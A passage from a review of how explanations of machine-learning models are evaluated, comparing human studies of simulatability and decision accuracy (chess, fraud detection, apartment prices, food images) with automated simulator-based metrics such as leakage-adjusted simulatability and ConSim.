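A chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) suggests that a good enough explanation can help people learn, at least compared with an empty one. Participants on Mechanical Turk solved up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. During practice, a computer recommended the best move after a mistake. One group received only the recommendation, and two other groups also received an explanation.

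One group saw explanations that added no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The other group saw explanations that named the tactic, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote both kinds themselves, so the experiment shows what an ideal explanation might achieve but doesn't test whether an explanation method can produce one from a model. The test puzzles came without recommendations or explanations.

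Shymanski and colleagues scored each attempt as 1/√(moves × seconds), which rewards people for solving a puzzle quickly and with few mistakes.

| Explanation during practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Uninformative | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people with uninformative explanations scored significantly higher than people with none. From these scores alone, a researcher would have concluded that an uninformative sentence improved performance. On the test, people who had seen informative explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen uninformative ones. They also scored higher than people who had seen no explanations, but not significantly.

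The evidence for teaching is therefore limited. It also depends on how the researchers filtered the data. They removed 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. These attempts may have been careless, but some could have come from people who were trying and hadn't learned the tactics.

Participants' opinions would not have helped anyone choose between the explanations, because the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how well they thought the computer explained its moves. Even a clear improvement on the test would have shown only that people had learned some chess, not that they understood how the computer chose its moves.

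### When correct decisions are the goal

An online shop that pays analysts to stop fraudulent orders wants correct decisions. The case for annotation quality is strongest here because it measures the outcome itself, while simulatability measures a skill that may or may not contribute to it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that people at work rarely have to predict a model's output. They think this ability is unlikely to be either necessary or sufficient for making better decisions with explanations.

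The shop also doesn't need to care how highlights lead to correct decisions. It benefits even if they only persuade analysts to accept an accurate model's predictions. But it should compare highlights with cheaper options, such as showing analysts only the prediction or using the model's predictions without an analyst.

Studies of experts don't always make these comparisons. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a system that showed predictions and explanations than with no system. No condition showed the predictions alone, so the experiment can't establish whether the explanations contributed anything.

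Jesus and colleagues did include that condition in a study of fraud detection, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Three professional analysts reviewed real payments to an online shop with the data alone, with the risk score from the shop's model, or with the score and an explanation. The study attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. However, half of the payments were fraudulent, far more than analysts would normally see, and the accuracy measure gave every mistake equal weight.

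Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts and new payments from the same shop, which used a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). They made several changes:

- They kept the actual fraud rate for payments under review, which was 15 percent.
- Analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work.
- Two new control conditions showed random or irrelevant explanations.
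- The measure of success was money instead of accuracy.

The new measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = total cost of wrong decisions / Σ (1 + λ)v

The sum runs over the legitimate payments. v is the value of a payment, and λ is the future business that the shop expects from the customer, as a multiple of v. Approving a fraudulent payment costs αv, where α covers fees, penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate one costs (β + δλ)v, where β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer's future business. This measure gives a mistake on a $2,000 order a hundred times the weight of a mistake on a $20 order, whereas accuracy would count them equally.

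With this design, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter improved decisions over the model's score alone. Several things changed between the two studies, so comparing them doesn't show which change mattered most. Both used the same three analysts, so neither is strong evidence about analysts in general. But they do show that annotation accuracy measures the outcome itself only if every correct label is worth about the same.

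A larger recent study also found no benefit. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 reviews of individual cases from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The models were logistic regression and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Both are simple by 2026 standards but still common in financial systems that must respond within milliseconds.

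The explanations were Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is the weighted average change in the model's output when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others. The eight variants in the study differ in what they substitute for the features left out of a combination, such as zeros, averages or values from similar cases.

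None of the eight variants significantly improved accuracy compared with no explanation. Their odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no difference. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the best variant implies a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so this variant could still have a useful benefit.

Three variants did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating, by about 50 to 60 percent, but others had little effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The concern is reasonable, but confidence ratings can't establish it, because a person can feel more certain without changing any answers. A better test would be how often people follow the machine's output when it is wrong.

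## Does a good result on one metric predict a good result on the other?

If explanations that help people predict a model also helped them reach correct answers, researchers could run only one kind of test. Few experiments have measured both. In one series with 3,800 participants, the people who could best predict a model were no better at correcting its mistakes, and seeing how the model worked sometimes made people worse at correcting them.

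### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. The two-feature model was

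price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model kept these coefficients and added six more. The researchers chose apartments that the two models priced nearly the same, so that any difference in people's answers would come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people joined one of five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model and the fifth had none. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed its price (g), saw the price it really gave (p) and then estimated what the apartment had sold for (e). If a is the actual selling price, this gives three errors:

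- *Simulation error*, |g − p|, is how far people are from predicting the model.
- *Deviation*, |e − p|, is how far their own estimate is from the model's price. It is low when people follow the model.
- *Prediction error*, |e − a|, is how far their own estimate is from the truth.

The relation (1 − m)(f − c) counts matching labels, so it doesn't apply to distances in dollars. A similar limit exists when researchers compare one estimate with both prices:

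| |e − p| − |e − a| | ≤ |p − a|

Deviation and prediction error therefore can't differ by more than the model's own error. But simulation error is calculated from g and prediction error from e. Because g and e are separate answers, a person can do very well on one measure and badly on the other, however accurate the model is.

Three more experiments followed, each with new participants. One divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. In another, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before hearing about a model. The last dropped the question about the model's price and, for half of the participants, added a warning when an apartment had an unusual layout.

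| Experiment | People recruited | Advantage in predicting the simple visible model | Loss in correcting an overpriced apartment when coefficients were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Prices divided by ten | 750 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Own estimates first | 1,000 | Not measured | None |
| No question about the model's price, no warning | 397 of 800 | Not measured | 0.4 |
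| The same with a warning | 403 of 800 | Not measured | 0.0 and 0.2 on two apartments, neither significant |

The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics as t√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). On this scale, the advantage in predicting the simple visible model's output is large, and the loss in correcting mistakes is small to moderate.

Participants could work out the price from the two coefficients they saw, so their advantage in prediction isn't surprising. This is close to Lipton's original sense of simulatability. Seeing the coefficients didn't help when there were eight. People who saw all eight were the worst at predicting the model in both experiments that measured this. Their own price estimates were also the least accurate, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

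When pricing ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's prices. In the first three experiments, there was no significant difference in how closely people followed the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one.

The experiment in which people gave their own estimates first also measured *weight of advice*, the fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the model's price that they moved after seeing that price. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model price of $1.1 million and changes to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. Weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the two models either (p = 0.21).

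### Why didn't the formula help people correct the model?

The overpriced apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The simple model's price is $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. Anyone with the formula can predict this price by multiplying and adding. To correct it, a person has to notice that the layout is odd and know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, neither of which is in the formula.

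The researchers made this apartment up, so it has no selling price to compare with people's estimates. They treated lower estimates as better because the model ignores the mismatch between bedrooms and bathrooms. People without a model also gave lower estimates than people with one.

This explains why the formula might not help, but not why it would do harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload, since people busy with coefficients may overlook the strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or given. Participants could see their guess of the model's price while making their own estimate. Those with the simple formula had correctly guessed that the model's price would be high. Those with a hidden model had often guessed too low because they assumed it would allow for the layout, and this mistake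 left them closer to a sensible price.

Anchoring on the guess can't be the whole reason, because people still corrected the visible model less in the last experiment, which didn't ask for a guess. The warning removed most of the difference, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the layout. But two coefficients are not much information, and people may have noticed the layout but accepted the price because they could see a reason for it. A warning would counteract that too.

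A pilot study suggests another way that learning a model can make people less independent of it. Participants with the simple formula gave initial estimates closer to the model's price than other participants did, even before they had seen that price. They had probably learned the formula's values of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot from earlier examples. Using those values would improve their estimates for ordinary apartments but worsen them for unusual ones.

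The results are harder to interpret for another apartment that the models overpriced, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the models priced it at about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients gave estimates much further from the selling price (p < 0.001) but not significantly closer to the model's price. An estimate between the two prices gets closer to one as it moves away from the other, so both results are possible only if many estimates fell outside that range. The three-bathroom apartment is better evidence because the loss appeared in three of the four experiments.

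### Fat content on a plate of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked different people the two questions. Both of their experiments used 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that decided whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 percent of the time.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations saw two kinds, in separate blocks of 12 photographs. One kind showed four plates the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

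| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct overall | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Making the decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |

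The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but people making the decision corrected 63 percent of the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar plates and 48 percent when it listed ingredients (p = 0.01). This difference did not appear in overall decision accuracy because only a quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

Preferences predicted performance even less reliably. People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the AI that showed similar plates and said they would rather use it to assess food. People who actually assessed food preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, although they corrected fewer of its errors. Hase and Bansal also found that ratings were a poor predictor of performance. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the simple visible model than in the complex hidden one, but they didn't follow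 it more closely.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. Predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, and participants found ingredient lists more demanding than similar plates. When people make their own decisions, they can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. As support, the researchers point to 11 people who made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which also forces attention. Eight preferred similar plates, like the people in the prediction experiment. But eight out of 11 could easily be chance, and most of these participants were graduate students rather than crowd workers.

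The tie on the prediction test is weak evidence that the explanations were equally good at revealing the AI's behaviour. Participants could see the true fat content, so someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI 75 percent of the time, but participants matched it only 64 percent of the time. Many must have been confused, careless or misled, and that much noise could hide a real difference. The difference in corrected errors is better supported, since Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

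### What people need to know already

To correct a model, people need to know something that its explanation doesn't contain. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turn this into a formal argument. They separate three things that a person can understand about an item:

- the task, meaning which label is correct;
- the model, meaning which label it predicts;
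- the model's error, meaning whether that prediction is wrong.

A review of 32 studies classified every behavioural measure as testing people's understanding of the model, the task, the model's errors, or some combination of these. Only a handful of the studies tested both whether people understood the model and whether they could do the task. In a two-class task, a person who sees the prediction and knows whether it is wrong also knows the correct label, so understanding the error is the same as understanding the task.

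Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. Suppose a model files an article about a bankrupt maker of basketballs under "sports", and the explanation highlights "basketball". The alien learns that this string of letters goes with "sports" and can then predict the model's choices better. But the alien has no way to know that the article belongs under "business". A human reader can recognize the mistake and see from the highlight where the model went wrong.

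The general argument has three steps:

1. Explanation methods compute an explanation from the model and the input, without using the correct label.
2. Once the model and the input are fixed, the explanation therefore contains no further information about the correct label or about whether the prediction is wrong.
3. Someone with no knowledge of the task can do no better than follow the model's predictions, with or without explanations.

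Any gain beyond that must come from what people already know. They might know which features are relevant (the word "Chicago" shouldn't count as evidence that a hotel review is fake) or how a feature should affect the answer (more education shouldn't lower a predicted income). An explanation can also teach people something new about the task, but they need some prior knowledge to understand it.

The argument is more convincing for correct labels than for errors. Its second step assumes the model is known, but users don't know all of it. An explanation might show them that a prediction was a close call. If they know that close calls are wrong more often, they could pick out the riskier predictions without understanding the subject. In a two-class task, they would still do best to follow each prediction that was more likely right than wrong.

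Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who judged whether the person in a profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed an age and a level of education, with a made-up prediction and one of the two features highlighted. For 106 people, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B". These participants agreed with the predictions 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for people who saw the real names.

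The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. These participants agreed with 90.7 percent of predictions when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6 percent of the same predictions when it highlighted age (p = 0.017). So the explanation affected their agreement, and the effect depended on their beliefs. However, the profiles had no true incomes, so the experiment measured agreement and can't show that anyone recognised errors better. Chen and colleagues also say that it doesn't directly test their theorems.

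Participants' knowledge of the task may explain why the food experiment and the wild bee study conflict. Photographs of similar plates helped people reject the AI's errors more often than ingredient lists did, but photographs of similar bees led people to accept more errors than other explanations did. Most people shown a plate of fries can see that the AI has confused churros with sweet potato fries, but few can tell that three photographs show the wrong species of bee. The bee photographs therefore only make the prediction look well supported. The studies differed in many other ways, and nobody has directly tested whether task knowledge explains the conflict.

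### Guessing the wrong label

Predicting that a model will fail is a different skill from predicting how it will fail. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested only the second. They showed crowd workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. The classifier was 78.67 percent accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Workers saw the correct label, were told that the classifier had given a different one, and tried to pick the classifier's label from five options.

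Some workers also saw five saliency maps from three methods, including Grad-CAM. In the first experiment, workers with maps chose the right option 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent without maps. The two groups saw different photographs, and many workers were in both groups. A second, stricter experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, and no worker was in both. Maps again lowered accuracy, from 73 to 63 percent (p < 0.01).

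| Likely cause of the classifier's error | Photographs | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The classifier chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The background misled the classifier | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself doubtful | 6 | 77% | 67% |

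The design probably explains part of the result. The four other options came at random from the 1,000 categories, so most looked nothing like the photograph. A worker could do well by picking the label the object most resembled, and five extra pictures may only have distracted from that. Accuracy fell by 18 points where the object looked like something else, which fits this idea, but it fell just as much where the background had caused the classifier's error. Maps seem slightly more useful when the classifier relied on a particular part of the picture, but those gains were not significant.

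Colin and colleagues found the opposite with Grad-CAM, but their participants could study examples of one consistent bias, the classifier's reliance on snow and grass, before predicting new cases. Shen and Huang gave workers single errors from a classifier with 1,000 possible answers, with no practice and no common pattern to learn. Both studies measured simulatability, so a good result on one test of this metric may not carry over to another.

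### Explanations that suit one test

More recent work looks at why an explanation might suit one test and not another. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, compared explanations that gave each feature a weight. They varied three properties:

- An explanation is *faithful* if its weights can reproduce the AI's outputs for inputs close to the one explained.
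- It is *sparse* if most of its weights are zero.
- It is *robust* if similar inputs get similar weights.

Participants worked on cases of imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on medical knowledge. In place of an AI, the researchers used mathematical functions they had written. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks.

| Test | What participants had to decide | Expected best explanation | Result for all participants |
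|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Is the alien healthy, according to the function? | Faithful or sparse | Faithful was clearly better only than sparse and robust combined |
| Counterfactual simulation | Did the alien's risk score rise after one measurement changed? | Robust | Robust was clearly better only than sparse |
| Forbidden feature | Did a doctor use a trait that the rules prohibit? | Faithful | Faithful was better than all three alternatives |

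A curve that rises overall but has small waves in it shows the difference between the last two tests. At a point where a wave is falling, a faithful explanation gives a negative weight, because it describes how the function behaves nearby. If the measurement then increases by the width of several waves, the risk score goes up, the opposite of what the weight indicated. A robust explanation leaves out the waves and describes the overall rise. Leaving out small effects is a mistake in the forbidden feature test, because the participant needs to find a small effect of the prohibited trait.

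This reasoning is sound, but the experiment is a limited test of it. Each group had about ten people, and only 7 of the 17 differences the researchers expected were significant. Among the better-scoring half of participants, 13 of the 17 were significant, but selecting people by their scores makes differences look clearer than they are. The researchers also chose many of the questions because they expected them to show the effect, and they used a different function for each type of test, so we can't tell from the results how much of the effect came from the test and how much from the function.

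None of Nofshin and colleagues' three tests required a ground-truth label, so they don't show how simulatability relates to annotation quality. But they do give a reason to expect that a good result on one test will be a poor predictor of a good result on another. An explanation has to leave out some information, and what is unnecessary for one test may be necessary for another.

### How far do results transfer?

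These experiments show that a good result on one metric doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, but they don't show that the two metrics usually conflict. The apartment series compared four presentations of a model, and the food experiments compared two kinds of explanation. Estimating how closely the metrics' rankings agree would take many more explanation methods, each scored on both metrics with the same items. The harm from visible coefficients also disappeared when people made their own estimates first, so it depended on the procedure.

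A good result on one metric is most likely to predict a good result on the other when researchers score the same answers both ways and the model is usually right, because participants who follow the model will then usually be correct. In González and colleagues' study, participants did the same task with both models, but highlights raised both scores for the normal model and raised one score while lowering the other for the model with the last-word rule.

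When the questions are separate, this arithmetic link disappears, and what people know and pay attention to matters more. Someone can predict the model's price for a three-bathroom apartment exactly without considering whether that price makes sense. A person who knows the property market can correct the price without knowing how the model produced it. An explanation can improve both scores if it shows people the model's reasoning and they know enough to judge it, but few of these studies measured that knowledge separately.

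The evidence is also old or artificial. The apartment model was a linear regression, the image classifier dates from 2020 or earlier, and the other studies in this comparison used simulated AI. Baer and colleagues' 2026 experiment can't be used to test whether one score predicts the other, because its design made the two scores identical. A modern language model can explain itself in fluent prose, which may be easier to follow than coefficients and harder to doubt. We therefore can't infer from the apartment-price results whether people who predict such a model well can also correct its mistakes.

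## Can a model stand in for the human participant?

Human studies are slow and expensive, so most of them compare only a few explanation methods. *Automated simulatability* is a cheaper alternative in which a second model, the *simulator*, takes the participant's place. It predicts the first model's output from the input alone, and again from the input and an explanation. If S is the simulator's answer and M is the first model's prediction, the score is

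P(S = M | input and explanation) − P(S = M | input alone)

Some researchers train a small simulator on thousands of the first model's outputs, while others prompt a large language model with examples.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. The simulator's answers might look like this:

| What the simulator receives | Matches where the classifier is right (of 80) | Matches where it is wrong (of 20) | Scored against predictions | Scored against ground-truth labels |
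|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 66 | 4 | 70% | 82% |
| Review and explanation | 76 | 14 | 90% | 82% |
| Difference | +10 | +10 | +20 points | 0 |

The explanations help the simulator match ten more of the classifier's correct predictions and ten more of its errors. This raises the simulator's score by 20 points when the answer key is the classifier's predictions, but not at all when the key is the ground-truth labels, because the ten extra errors count as wrong labels and cancel the ten extra correct ones. The choice of answer key therefore matters as much with a simulator as it does with people.

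### Scoring a simulator against the correct answers

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* scored its simulator against the correct answers instead of the studied models' predictions, because noise had made those predictions too erratic to simulate. The models were versions of T5-Base, a small Google language model, that answered questions and gave one-sentence explanations. On a set of commonsense questions called CoS-E, explanations written by people raised the simulator's accuracy by 21.3 points, while explanations from a model that gave its answer and explanation together lowered it by 6.2 points.

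According to the paper's appendix, an explanation can get a negative score when the model chooses a wrong answer and the explanation supports it, because the explanation then steers the simulator away from the correct answer. If the simulator were scored against the model's predictions instead, the same explanation would normally help, or at least do no harm. A low score may therefore mean either that the explanations are poor or that the model often answers wrongly, according to the appendix. The second possibility is serious here because the model that explained its own answers got only 64.8 percent of these questions right.

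Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, report a "simulatability score" that follows this approach. They also used T5-Base and a later version of the same questions. The simulator answered 57.0 percent of the questions correctly without explanations and 43.9 percent with generated explanations, for a score of −13.1. A second set of generated explanations scored −12.4. Accuracy is measured against the ground-truth labels.

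In this case, the model that wrote the explanations received the question and the answer options but never chose an answer, so there was no prediction to use as the answer key. The score measures whether the explanations help another model answer correctly, which makes it an automated version of annotation quality.

Leakage affects this version too, but here the explanation leaks the correct answer. Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 human-written explanations from CoS-E by hand and found that 44.8 percent gave away the answer without adding any background knowledge. One explanation for where to find a cheap book read "discount shop retail shop", and the correct option was "discount store". A simulator trained with such explanations answered 96.3 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 58.0 percent of questions whose explanations neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge.

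### Adjusting the score for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the model's predictions as the key and tried to control for leakage. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a simulator on the model's outputs, sometimes withholding the input or the explanation so that it learns to use both.
2. For each test item, collect three predictions from the simulator: one from the input and explanation, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone.
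3. Call the item "leaking" if the explanation alone was enough to predict the output.
4. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups, calculate the average gain from adding the explanation to the input.
5. Average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

For item i, let aᵢ be 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the input and explanation, and 0 if not. Let bᵢ be the same for the input alone. Then

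LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ), over the n₀ non-leaking items

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ), over the n₁ leaking items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The equal weights matter because most explanations leak by this test, and the few that don't would barely affect a plain average. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85 percent of the time on CoS-E and 97 percent on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

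In the film review example, suppose that 90 of the 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 63 to 85, a gain of 24.4 points. On the other 10, they lower it from 7 to 5, a loss of 20 points. The plain gain is still 20 points, but LAS is only 2.2.

However, the adjustment still rewards leakage. If the explanations only stated the classifier's output on those 90 reviews and had no effect on the other 10, the simulator would get all 90 right instead of 63. That is a gain of 30 points, so LAS would be 15, well above the score of the explanations in the example. The leakage test also can't distinguish a bare statement of the answer from a good argument that makes the answer obvious. Hase and colleagues accept that good explanations often leak, and say that leaking doesn't by itself make an explanation bad.

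The adjustment changed which explanations looked best. The table gives the results for commonsense questions, where all the models generating explanations were versions of T5-Base.

| Who or what wrote the explanation | Simulator's accuracy with input and explanation | LAS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 (±3.8) |
| A model that explains every option before a classifier chooses one | 88.5% | 10.3 (±3.4) |
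| A model that explains before a separate classifier answers | 82.2% | 3.8 (±1.8) |
| A model that answers and then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 (±4.0) |
| A model trained on both tasks that explains without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 (±3.6) |

The model that answered and then explained its answer was the easiest to predict, but its LAS was close to zero.

### Did the simulator agree with people?

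To check the automated score, three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's. The correlation was only 0.29 for whether an explanation helped, hurt or made no difference on a particular item. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* later described the agreement between automated and human scores as "moderate to high", which overstates the second figure.

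T5 and the researchers agreed only weakly, on 351 of the 600 items, or 58.5 percent. The researchers found that the explanation made no difference on 438 items, so a program that always answered "no difference" would have agreed with them 73 percent of the time. An explanation helped T5 on 159 items, but it helped the researchers on only 50 of those.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to T5. The researchers chose items to include roughly equal shares of T5's different outcomes, which overrepresents cases where the explanation changed its answer. The human scores were also noisy, because the answers with and without an explanation came from different people. T5 had trained on the model's outputs, while the people had no training period, and that difference would remain even in a better experiment. Models and people were each better at predicting their own kind, by an average of 12.8 points.

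The researchers also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations, but these ratings did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

### Asking about related questions

Another way to limit leakage is to ask about an input the explanation wasn't written for. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

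The test has three stages. Language models first write related questions, known as counterfactuals. People then decide which answer, if any, the original explanation implies for each one. Finally, the researchers ask the explained model those questions and calculate its *simulation precision*:

precision = (1/|C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)]

C\* is the set of counterfactuals for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the answer people infer for counterfactual x′, and M(x′) is the answer the model gives. The bracketed expression equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

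People can use their own knowledge only to fill gaps in the explanation. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, people should infer that it would answer that pigs can too, because they know pigs are omnivores. They should set aside their knowledge that pigs can't hold chopsticks, since the explanation overrides it. If the explanation is only that omnivores eat meat, it implies nothing about chopsticks, so the question about pigs doesn't count.

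This rule makes the judgements more consistent, but it can penalise a truthful explanation. If the model mistakenly believes that pigs aren't omnivores, it may answer "no" in agreement with its explanation, and the answer still counts against the explanation. The researchers accepted this because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long.

Precision covers only the questions in C\*, so an explanation could score well by implying very little. A second measure, *generality*, therefore shows how varied those questions are. It is one minus their average similarity. Generality and precision were almost uncorrelated.

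On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision averaged about 80 percent, and GPT-4 scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-3.5. Precision was no higher for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written afterwards. It also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012), so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

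Precision doesn't measure improvement over a condition without explanations. People and GPT-4 would agree on many factual questions anyway, so a precision of 80 percent doesn't show how much the explanations added. In one useful control, the researchers made the model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. This shows that the test can detect a badly misleading explanation.

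GPT-4 replaced the human simulators on a second task, predicting which of two replies people would prefer. The researchers first measured how well its judgements agreed with people's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Two people | GPT-3.5 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Preferred replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

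GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on the second task people did not agree with each other very well. GPT-4 was also one of the models under study, so it sometimes predicted its own answers. It could have done this by choosing the reply it preferred, without relying on the explanation.

According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Limpijankit and colleagues extended this kind of test in 2025 to tasks where models write longer text. They found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. The paper also cites two 2026 papers by Hong and Roth, which found that models' written reasoning was much more useful than highlights put into words for predicting the models' answers on changed inputs.

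### Simulators that bypass the explanation

In 2025, Poché and colleagues introduced ConSim, which uses a large language model as the simulator. It tests concept-based explanations, which describe patterns in a model's internal activity with lists of words. The simulator's prompt contains 20 texts with the predictions of the classifier being explained, and can include explanations. The simulator then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts that come without explanations. Half of the 40 texts are ones the classifier got wrong, much as in Hase and Bansal's human study.

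ConSim ranked explanation methods fairly consistently across datasets and simulators. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché and a largely different team broadly reproduced that ranking but questioned what it meant. They used six text datasets and four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B), and added written explanations and highlights described in words.

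The explanations made little difference. For the first three simulators, concept-based explanations generally added one to three points, while written explanations gave no reliable gain. LIME highlights gave a significant gain only for Qwen. Llama did significantly worse with explanations in four of five comparisons. The researchers also compared ten highlighting methods, using up to 10,000 predictions for each. LIME scored highest, but its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 points, and no two methods differed significantly.

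They suspect that simulators mostly rely on what they already know about the task. Some simulators received only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, but still matched more than 70 percent of its outputs on several datasets. Half of the outputs were wrong, so these simulators must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors.

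Balanced sampling prevents a simulator from succeeding by giving the correct labels, but a simulator can still succeed if it tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier. This problem would be less obvious in a study with people. Some of the "errors" may also be examples with doubtful labels, where both models' answers are reasonable.

On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators failed in the opposite way. They usually gave the correct label, and matched the classifier only 45 to 53 percent of the time. Telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even if they disagreed with it didn't solve the problem, and generally lowered scores across the datasets.

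The content of an explanation also mattered surprisingly little. Two methods for explaining a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons both scored 71.2 percent, though they explained "dentist" differently. One associated the class with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other gave only "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence against it.

ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut, so that the simulator can't answer from the names alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this defence with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the class, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". It scored highest, 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best real method. With the class names visible, it added only 0.2 points. A real method may get part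 of its score in the same way, since the concept "teeth" also reveals which class is "dentist".

The paper recommends several remedies:

- include extra examples of the model's errors;
- add an empty explanation that leaks the label, as a baseline;
- report results separately for several simulators, and favour more capable ones;
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect;
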